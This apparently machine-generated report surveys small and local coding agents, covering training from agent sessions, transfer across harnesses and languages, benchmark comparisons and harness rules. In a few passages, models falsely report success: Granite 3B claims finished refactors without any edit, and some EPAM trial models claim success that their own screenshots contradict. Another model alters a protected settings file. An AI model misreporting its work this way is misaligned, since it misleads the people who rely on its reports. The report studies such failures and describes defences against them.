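*SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) tests how small a model can be and still work this way. It trained models from scratch on 1.76 million recorded sessions of coding agents, in a single pass of about 63 to 65 billion tokens per model. Unlike other language models, they had no general training on books, web pages or ordinary code collections. Each model then worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same four tools that OpenHands provides.

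Chai compared a standard design with an improved one on 91 tasks. Model sizes exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers.

| Parameters | Solved, standard design | Solved, improved design |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8 million | 0 | 3 |
| About 340 million | 15 | 23 |
| About 905 million | 25 | 34 |

The smallest model has only 56.3 million parameters, including embeddings, which take about 113 MB at 16 bits. In one success, it fixed a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled data, using 25 tool calls. A function returned the original dictionary of attributes instead of a copy, so changing the result also changed the input. The bug report had already suggested returning a copy.

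The 91 tasks are easy tasks that at least three small models had solved in earlier tests, so scores on all 500 would be much lower. Each model had one try per task, and three successes could have been one or five in another run. Chai removed the benchmark's problem statements and original fixes from the training data and found no overlap between the training changes and the fixes for 453 of the 484 tasks that could be graded offline.

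The results suggest that even very small models can learn much of an agent's routine of finding a file, reading it, editing it, running something and stopping. But going from 22.8 million to 905 million parameters raised the number of solved tasks from 3 to 34. Design also mattered, since the improved 341-million model nearly matched a standard one with more than twice as many parameters. Size apparently matters most for working out the fix when it isn't in the report, though Chai's totals alone can't confirm that. The recorded sessions presumably came from much stronger models, so the small ones also had good examples to copy.

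### Other harnesses and other languages

Someone who downloads a model may not use the harness it was trained in. Du and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in each of three harnesses. They also tested its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another company made by training Qwen3.6 further.

| SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
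| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64.0% | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| The same model, trained in that harness | 70.4% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.4% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev | 67.0% | 66.8% | 64.8% |

The trained copies gained 6 to 9 points, more than the next model generation brought. Du and colleagues report each copy's best score during training, measured on the benchmark itself, which overstates the result. In OpenHands, the copy's best score was 70.4 percent, but it finished training at 68.6 percent.

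KAT-Coder's gains did not carry over to every harness. It beat Qwen3.6 by about 3 points in Claude Code, the harness its developer reports results for, and by 4 in OpenCode, but did slightly worse in OpenHands. The Qwen team also found that more training on one harness's runs improved results in that harness, but that models trained on OpenHands runs did poorly in SWE-agent.

As a remedy, the Qwen team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on 21 tool-call formats. The model's SWE-bench Verified score rose as the number of formats grew, with the amount of data held fixed. In the team's own test of five harness formats, the model wrote correct calls 92.7 percent of the time on average, while GLM-4.7 scored 100 percent in one format and 0 percent in another.

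Mehta and colleagues got better results with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. They trained it in a simple loop with only a command line, and it improved in two harnesses it had not trained in. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it rose from 67.4 to 82.0 percent, though someone else measured the first figure. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take hours, it solved 5 of 20, up from 1. A larger model may generalise better, or the training tasks, which experts wrote for this purpose, may teach habits that depend less on the harness.

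Transfer between languages is just as uneven. Tao and colleagues trained their test agent only on Python. It wrote valid tests for 66.7 percent of Rust tasks and 58.3 percent of C++ tasks, about as well as in Python, but for only 26.1 percent in C and 2.4 percent in Java, so gains measured in Python can't be assumed to carry over to Java. Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained on many languages, although about 98 percent of its planted bugs were in Python. It trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 7 to 8 points on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified and by 9 to 16 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, whose tasks are in other languages.

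### Does this training close the gap?

Tao and colleagues' figures allow a direct comparison between a local model and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, on the same tasks.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 81.5% | 20.3 |
| Own tests, Qwen untrained | 57.3% | 85.7% | 28.4 |
| Own tests, Qwen trained | 72.6% | 85.7% | 13.1 |
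| Hidden tests, Qwen untrained | 69.4% | 89.7% | 20.3 |
| Hidden tests, Qwen trained | 77.6% | 89.7% | 12.1 |

Giving both models the loop without extra training widened the gap by 8 points, because the stronger model wrote better tests. Giving both the hidden tests did not change the gap. Only extra training for the small model narrowed it, to 13 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol received no extra training, so the result doesn't show whether the gap would still narrow if both models were trained this way.

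Frontier models do not stand still. Reinforcement learning on graded tasks is now a standard stage in training coding agents, as Mehta and colleagues note, and large models still improve from more of it:

| Model before training | Parameters | Benchmark | Before | After | Who trained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 70.4% | Du and colleagues |
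| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1 trillion | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | Mehta and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1 trillion | FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% | Cognition |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | Cognition |

The Cognition figures come from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Cognition sells these models and built FrontierCode, so independent tests might show smaller gains. Both Kimi models had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and Pan and colleagues take their result as evidence against a ceiling on what such training can add. Points on different benchmarks are not equivalent, but nothing in the table suggests that small models gain more than large ones.

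Large models also still have bad testing habits that training could fix. Before its extra training, Kimi K2.7 Code sometimes tested only the cases its code already handled. One task required default values in both named and anonymous functions, but the model wrote and tested code only for the anonymous form. After training, it started with the named-function example from the task description, then looked for cases its code might get wrong.

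Small models can learn by imitating larger models' successful runs, which takes less compute than discovering the same methods by trial and error. Alibaba and Tao and colleagues both trained models this way, but the student usually falls short of its teacher. Even after reinforcement learning, Tao and colleagues' test agent reached 62.2 percent valid tests, compared with 73.4 percent for the DeepSeek model it had imitated. A frontier laboratory can run more attempts on harder tasks, and its stronger models solve enough of those tasks to learn from them.

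## Which programming jobs can a local agent finish?

People who have given local agents practical jobs report fairly consistently that the agents usually finish small, clearly described changes to existing code but often fail when they have to decide what the change should be. The best evidence comes from tests that repeat each job and check the result automatically. Trials with one run per model are weaker evidence, and accounts of daily use are weaker still, although these accounts cover work that no benchmark includes.

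### Repeated tests with automatic checks

Simon Couch has given models a small job on three occasions, most recently in *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding* (2026). The model works in an ordinary harness and has to refactor (reorganise without changing what the code does) part of a project in R, a statistics language. The job takes only a few tool calls, and unit tests check the result.

| Date | Model | Successes in 10 attempts |
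|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Frontier models | 8 to 10 |
| December 2025 | Every local model tested | 0 |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 9 |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 9 |
| September 2026 | Granite 4.2 8B | 8 |
| September 2026 | Ornith 1.5 9B | 6 |
| September 2026 | Three models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters | 0 |

Granite 4.2 8B did as well as OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. Couch calls the September job a simpler refactor in one place and a rerun of the same test in another, so the September models may have had an easier task. Eight successes in ten attempts are also consistent with a true success rate between about 50 and 95 percent.

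None of the three smallest models changed the file it was supposed to change. Granite 4.2 3B made 68 tool calls without making an edit, yet in most attempts it reported that the refactor was done. LFM 2.5 2.6B kept confusing two file names that differ only in whether they use a hyphen or an underscore. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model suggested some code but never called a tool.

The larger models got further before they failed. One Granite 8B attempt ran for 59 minutes, filled the context window and left the file so damaged that R could not parse it. Many of Ornith's edits were badly broken too, but it often kept running tests and repaired the damage before it stopped.

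*Benchmarking Local Coding LLMs*, published by the developer kuroko in April 2026, covered a wider range of work, with 11 tasks and 232 runs on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The tasks included fixing a misspelling in three files, repairing a security hole, adding a command-line option and writing a test suite. When grading work with existing tests, kuroko compared a fingerprint of each test file before and after the run and counted any edit as a failure. Kuroko used mutation testing to check tests that the model wrote.

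| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed every time | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, 3-bit | 29 of 29 | 11 of 11 | 82 s |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27 of 33 | 9 of 11 | 24 s |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 of 33 | 6 of 11 | 32 s |
| Devstral 24B | 13 of 33 | 4 of 11 | 70 s |

The 9-billion-parameter model handled the misspelling, a rename across three files, debugging and the security repair. It failed only the two tasks that needed new structure, which were extracting a shared helper from four similar functions and adding the command-line option.

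These scores come from a setup that kuroko tuned to the tasks. Faults in the agent and the checks made the first results misleading. One check searched the harness's log files for the misspelled word, so a correct fix counted as a failure. On the TypeScript task, Qwen3.6 edited the code correctly, then installed a missing compiler, which changed a protected settings file. It passed one of three runs, then all three after kuroko installed the compiler in advance. The repeated runs used the same random seed, so three passes on a task are weaker evidence than three independent passes.

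### Trials with one run per model

Another 2026 trial compared six agents on one broken Python project of about 350 lines in four files. Ten planted bugs made 13 of its 35 tests fail. Four local models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each received the code, the tests and an instruction to leave the tests alone. All six got all 35 tests to pass without changing them. Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B was fastest at 32 seconds, and Sonnet took 113 seconds, perhaps because it checked its work more. The trial shows that a local model can finish this kind of repair, but not which agent is better, since all six succeeded.

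The same local models' results varied much more when they had to write a small Lisp interpreter from scratch, with 58 tests as the specification. Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B passed all 58 tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 41 and Qwen3-Coder passed 9. The models got no feedback or chance to revise in this round, which may explain part of the difference.

Raschka ran local models on a personal set of five small coding tasks. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and the similarly sized North Mini Code solved four of them in Qwen Code and all five in Claude Code. Codex used about half as many tokens as Claude Code for a similar result. In a separate test without a harness, each model had to choose the next tool call in five situations. Qwen3.6 chose well in three and North Mini Code in one. In one case, Qwen3.6 asked the user for clarification when it should have opened a file. Five tasks are too few to rank the harnesses,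 but the two tests suggest that a harness makes up for some of a model's poor choices.

*Qwen vs Gemma*, from the software services company EPAM, describes a harder trial on a working app of about 15,000 lines. The app is written in Dart, a language with much less public code than Python. The agent had to run the app on a Mac, test its change there and supply a screenshot, and a person then checked the result. The jobs were to operate the playback controls, change a settings screen, and replace the display shown during a swipe with a progress bar. Scores run from 0 to 3.

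| Model | Controls | Settings | Swipe display |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (cloud) | not tried | not tried | clean pass |
| GPT-5.4 mini (cloud) | 3 | 3 | service failure |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B (local, 4-bit) | 2 | 2, then 3 with extra instructions | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B (hosted by Google) | 3 | 2, with extra instructions | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (local, 4-bit) | 0 | 0, with extra instructions | not tried |

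Qwen3.6 was the only local model to finish the settings job well. It twice produced a buggy version of the swipe display, and one of those attempts used 9.4 million input tokens. Some models reported success on the swipe display when their own screenshots showed that they had failed. The local Gemma model crashed, so its zero scores are partly due to the software that ran it.

EPAM probably misread the token counters when it concluded that the local model, Qwen3.6, read 10 to 30 times as much input as GPT-5.4 mini. It lists 542,000 "reasoning" tokens for a GPT run that wrote only 2,600 tokens of output, so those were more likely input tokens that the server reused from its cache. If cached tokens are counted as input, GPT-5.4 mini read about 628,000 tokens on the first job and Qwen3.6 read 913,000.

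The cost measured in a single run is only a rough estimate. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested each pairing of agent and open-weight model three times, and the most expensive run typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. EPAM also let people guide the agents, so its scores describe supervised work.

### Daily use

*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) gives the most detailed account from a business. Ellis runs a small company that makes server software, mostly in Go, and spent about $12,000 on a graphics card with 96 GB of memory to run Qwen3.6 27B at 8 bits with its full context window.

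The card paid for itself, mainly through work that Ellis would not have sent to a cloud model. The local model read customers' diagnostic files and usage records, which in one case showed that a customer had under-reported its licences by a factor of four to five for more than a year. The recovered money covered the price of the card. The model also did well at adding new tools to arkade, an open-source installer, once Ellis had written detailed instructions in an `AGENTS.md` file, which agents read at the start of a session. It worked faster than human contributors and tested its own work.

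Ellis still does not trust the model with long unsupervised jobs, because it gets stuck in two kinds of loop. When asked which commands a program should add, it made reasonable suggestions and then repeated the same five for half an hour. When asked to add a `--json` option to every listing command, it did the first one or two and wrote tests for them, but then failed to suppress a warning that spoiled the output. Ellis suggested a workaround, but the model corrupted the file while trying to write it and kept trying. Experiments with automatic code review ended quickly because the model reported concurrency bugs that did not exist.

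Willison quotes a comment by Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, who says he uses the same model almost daily for "small mundane tasks" as a maintainer. Gerganov runs it in the Pi harness, stripped of nearly everything, with a short system prompt.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026), a company case study, provides a more systematic record of daily work, though the GLM models it covers are too large to count as local. It followed one developer on a production project for two 28-day periods, the first with Claude Opus in Claude Code and the second with GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 in OpenCode on four data-centre GPUs. Fixes made up 45.9 percent of the saved changes in the first period and 74.9 percent in the second, and the difference held at every level of task difficulty. But the harness also changed, the project was a month older, and the tasks were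 not randomly assigned, so the study does not show that the model alone caused the extra fixes.

Most of these trials predate Qwen3.8 27B, which came out in August, and all of them predate Qwen4-35B-A3B. Current local models can probably do somewhat more.

### What makes a job easy or hard

The clearest difference between jobs a local agent can finish and jobs it can't is how much the agent has to decide. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested this outside ordinary programming, on agents that build and repair simulations of electrical equipment. The main local model passed 73 percent of runs that involved repairing a faulty simulation, including some with 3,000 blocks, and 75 percent of runs that involved adding the next step to an existing design. It passed few that started from a written specification, which leaves open many questions that an existing design settles.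 *testing claude code against local 35b*, a personal benchmark with three runs per task, found a similar pattern. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model matched commercial tools on clearly specified work but fell behind on ambiguous jobs with several steps.

Wording alone can determine whether a local agent finishes a job. Ellis asked an earlier Qwen model to "explore this machine from every angle" and write a report on how people used it. The model read files one by one until its context was full, then invented file names. When Ellis asked it to take a quick look and say who used the machine and what for, it wrote a clear report.

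Project size matters less when the agent can search the code. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, generated 6,840 editing tasks and increased one kind of difficulty at a time, such as the number of functions the model had to ignore. Models without tools got worse as the programs grew. Agents stayed almost perfect up to 200 functions, because they could find the right code with a search command or write a script to make the edits. They did worse only when a single request contained 200 instructions.

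Balepur and colleagues then built a task that a search cannot solve. The agent received two classes (bundles of related code) that did nearly the same calculations but were written differently. It had to move the shared lines into a common parent and leave the few real differences in place. Accuracy fell steeply as the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines, although the edits stayed small. The agents preserved the program's behaviour more than 90 percent of the time, but often failed to identify the real differences.

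On real SWE-bench Verified tasks, the effect was in the same direction but weak. Success had a correlation of −0.20 with the number of calls an agent made to read and analyse code, and −0.16 with the number of lines it edited. All the agents in the study used cloud models. A local model has less room for what it reads, so it would probably run into trouble on smaller comparisons.

The number of files seems to matter mostly for weaker models. Devstral and Gemma failed kuroko's misspelling task, which covered three files, and both Qwen models passed it. The effect of the programming language is harder to judge from these trials. Devstral and Gemma also failed the only TypeScript task, and the app in EPAM's trial combined an uncommon language with a difficult job. But an 8-billion-parameter model coped with R, so a less common language does not rule out a small, well-defined change.

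Local models fall further behind larger models on longer jobs. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) ran the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash and the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Estimated time for a human engineer | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 62% | 77% |
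| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 36% | 68% |
| Over 1 hour | 2% | 36% |

A job that would take an engineer more than an hour is therefore a poor choice for a model like this, unless someone first splits it into smaller pieces. Liu and Han found that later local models do better on the long tasks, but they still trail frontier models by a wide margin.

### A setup for a small model

A good request leaves the model little to guess. For the `median` function, it could read:

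```
In stats.py, make median() return the mean of the two middle
values when the list has an even number of items.
Keep the function's name and parameters. Do not edit any tests.
To check: pytest tests/test_stats.py -x -q --tb=short
```

Standing facts about the project, such as its conventions and how to run it, can go in `AGENTS.md`. Stating the test command also saves the guessing that wasted test runs in other agents. The harness should then enforce the following rules:

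1. Run only the tests that concern the change, and run the full suite once at the end. A small, relevant selection of existing tests helped Agentless solve more tasks. In Lin and colleagues' experiment the local model did best when told to run tests only once, though that may have been luck.

2. Trim the output. In the command above, `-x` stops at the first failure and `--tb=short` shortens the error report. Long logs also cost more as a session goes on. On Couch's laptop, Granite 8B read 307 tokens a second at the start and only 45 to 75 when its context window was nearly full.

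3. Stop after three or four repairs and keep the version that passed the most checks. Kiecker and colleagues found that most of the gain comes within those first repairs. A time limit is useful as well, since one stuck attempt took almost half of the 2 hours and 10 minutes that Granite 8B needed for ten.

4. Interrupt repetition. On kuroko's misspelling task, 26 of Devstral's 41 edits failed, mostly because the text it wanted to replace did not match the file's spacing, and it kept retrying with almost the same text. Qwen3.5 9B hit the same error, changed its approach and succeeded. After two similar failures the harness can tell the model to reread the file or use another tool, and after a third it can end the run. Those numbers are a judgement. Lewis's package included a detector of this kind, but no one has measured its effect separately.

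5. Ignore the model's own report of success. The harness should confirm that the intended file has changed and then run the tests itself. That would have exposed every false report from Granite 3B.

6. Protect the tests by restoring them before the final check, and install everything the project needs beforehand so that the model has no reason to alter its settings.

7. If the model still fails, discard its changes and give the original request to a stronger model.

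No one has tested these rules together. The limit on repairs has the strongest evidence, a controlled comparison, and the response to repetition has the weakest.

### Handing work to a stronger model

Zhou and colleagues simulated the last rule using recorded runs from 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks for which both GLM models had complete records. GLM-4.7-Flash tried each task first. If it failed or ran out of time, GLM-4.7 started again from the original code. They also simulated a router that was given each task's difficulty and sent the long ones straight to the larger model.

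| Policy | Solved | GPU-hours | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 only | 71.2% | 2,585 | 42 min |
| Small model first, for up to 2 hours | 73.4% | 2,160 | 85 min |
| Router that knows the difficulty | 73.4% | 2,122 | not reported |

The hand-off saved 16 percent of the computing time but doubled the wait, so it suits jobs that run in the background. Knowing each task's difficulty perfectly saved only 1.5 percentage points more, so trying the small model and seeing whether it succeeds is almost as good as predicting which tasks it can do. The hand-off solved only about ten more tasks, a gain that any second attempt might have produced.

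This is a best case, because the benchmark's hidden tests decided when to hand a task to the larger model, and they caught every wrong change from the small one. A real project's tests would miss some. GLM-4.7-Flash fails a little over half of the tasks, so if the project's tests accepted a fifth of its wrong changes, about 11 percent of tasks would end with a bad change that never reached GLM-4.7. GLM-4.7 would have solved roughly half of those, so the combined score would drop to about 68 percent, below GLM-4.7 alone.

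Berlanga's *A Contextual Bandit for Cheap-vs-Expensive Code Generation*, a Stanford course report, tested the same idea with ordinary visible tests. The local Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote short Python functions, and the system called Claude Sonnet 4.6 only when those tests failed. Stricter tests then graded the result. On an extended version of HumanEval, the local model alone solved 79.3 percent of the problems, while Sonnet alone and the combination each solved 91.5 percent. The combination called Sonnet on 15 percent of the problems and cost 19 percent as much as using Sonnet for all of them. Results on MBPP were almost the same. More elaborate routers that learned when to call Sonnet did not reliably beat this rule. These benchmarks consist of single functions with good tests, so a real project would probably save less.

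Splitting one job between two models has done worse. In *My “Cheaper” AI Coding Handoff Cost 4× as Much*, Folkman (2026) had a frontier model make the first edit, then passed the whole conversation to a cheaper model. The hand-off cost $11.12 and passed three tests, while the frontier model alone passed four for $2.74. In Jain's studies, delegating to a local worker also raised the cost per success. According to *AgBench* (2026), mixed teams of local and cloud agents do not always lower the cloud bill because the cloud agent still has to read the task and the local agent's results, and coordination adds calls. In one arrangement, cloud calls rose from 770 to 3,206 when simultaneous tasks increased from one to eight.

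Saving money can also lower quality. Peng and colleagues replayed their developer's work under different rules for dividing it between Claude and the company's own model. Each share of work moved to the company's model saved money but added faulty changes, so no rule beat sending everything to Claude on both cost and defects.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) passed individual failed steps from very small Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) to a stronger model. The stronger model's recovery rate varied sharply with the type of failure, although the test sets were small. A user whose local agent has failed should therefore reread the request before paying for another model, because both models would probably fail if the request left out a requirement.
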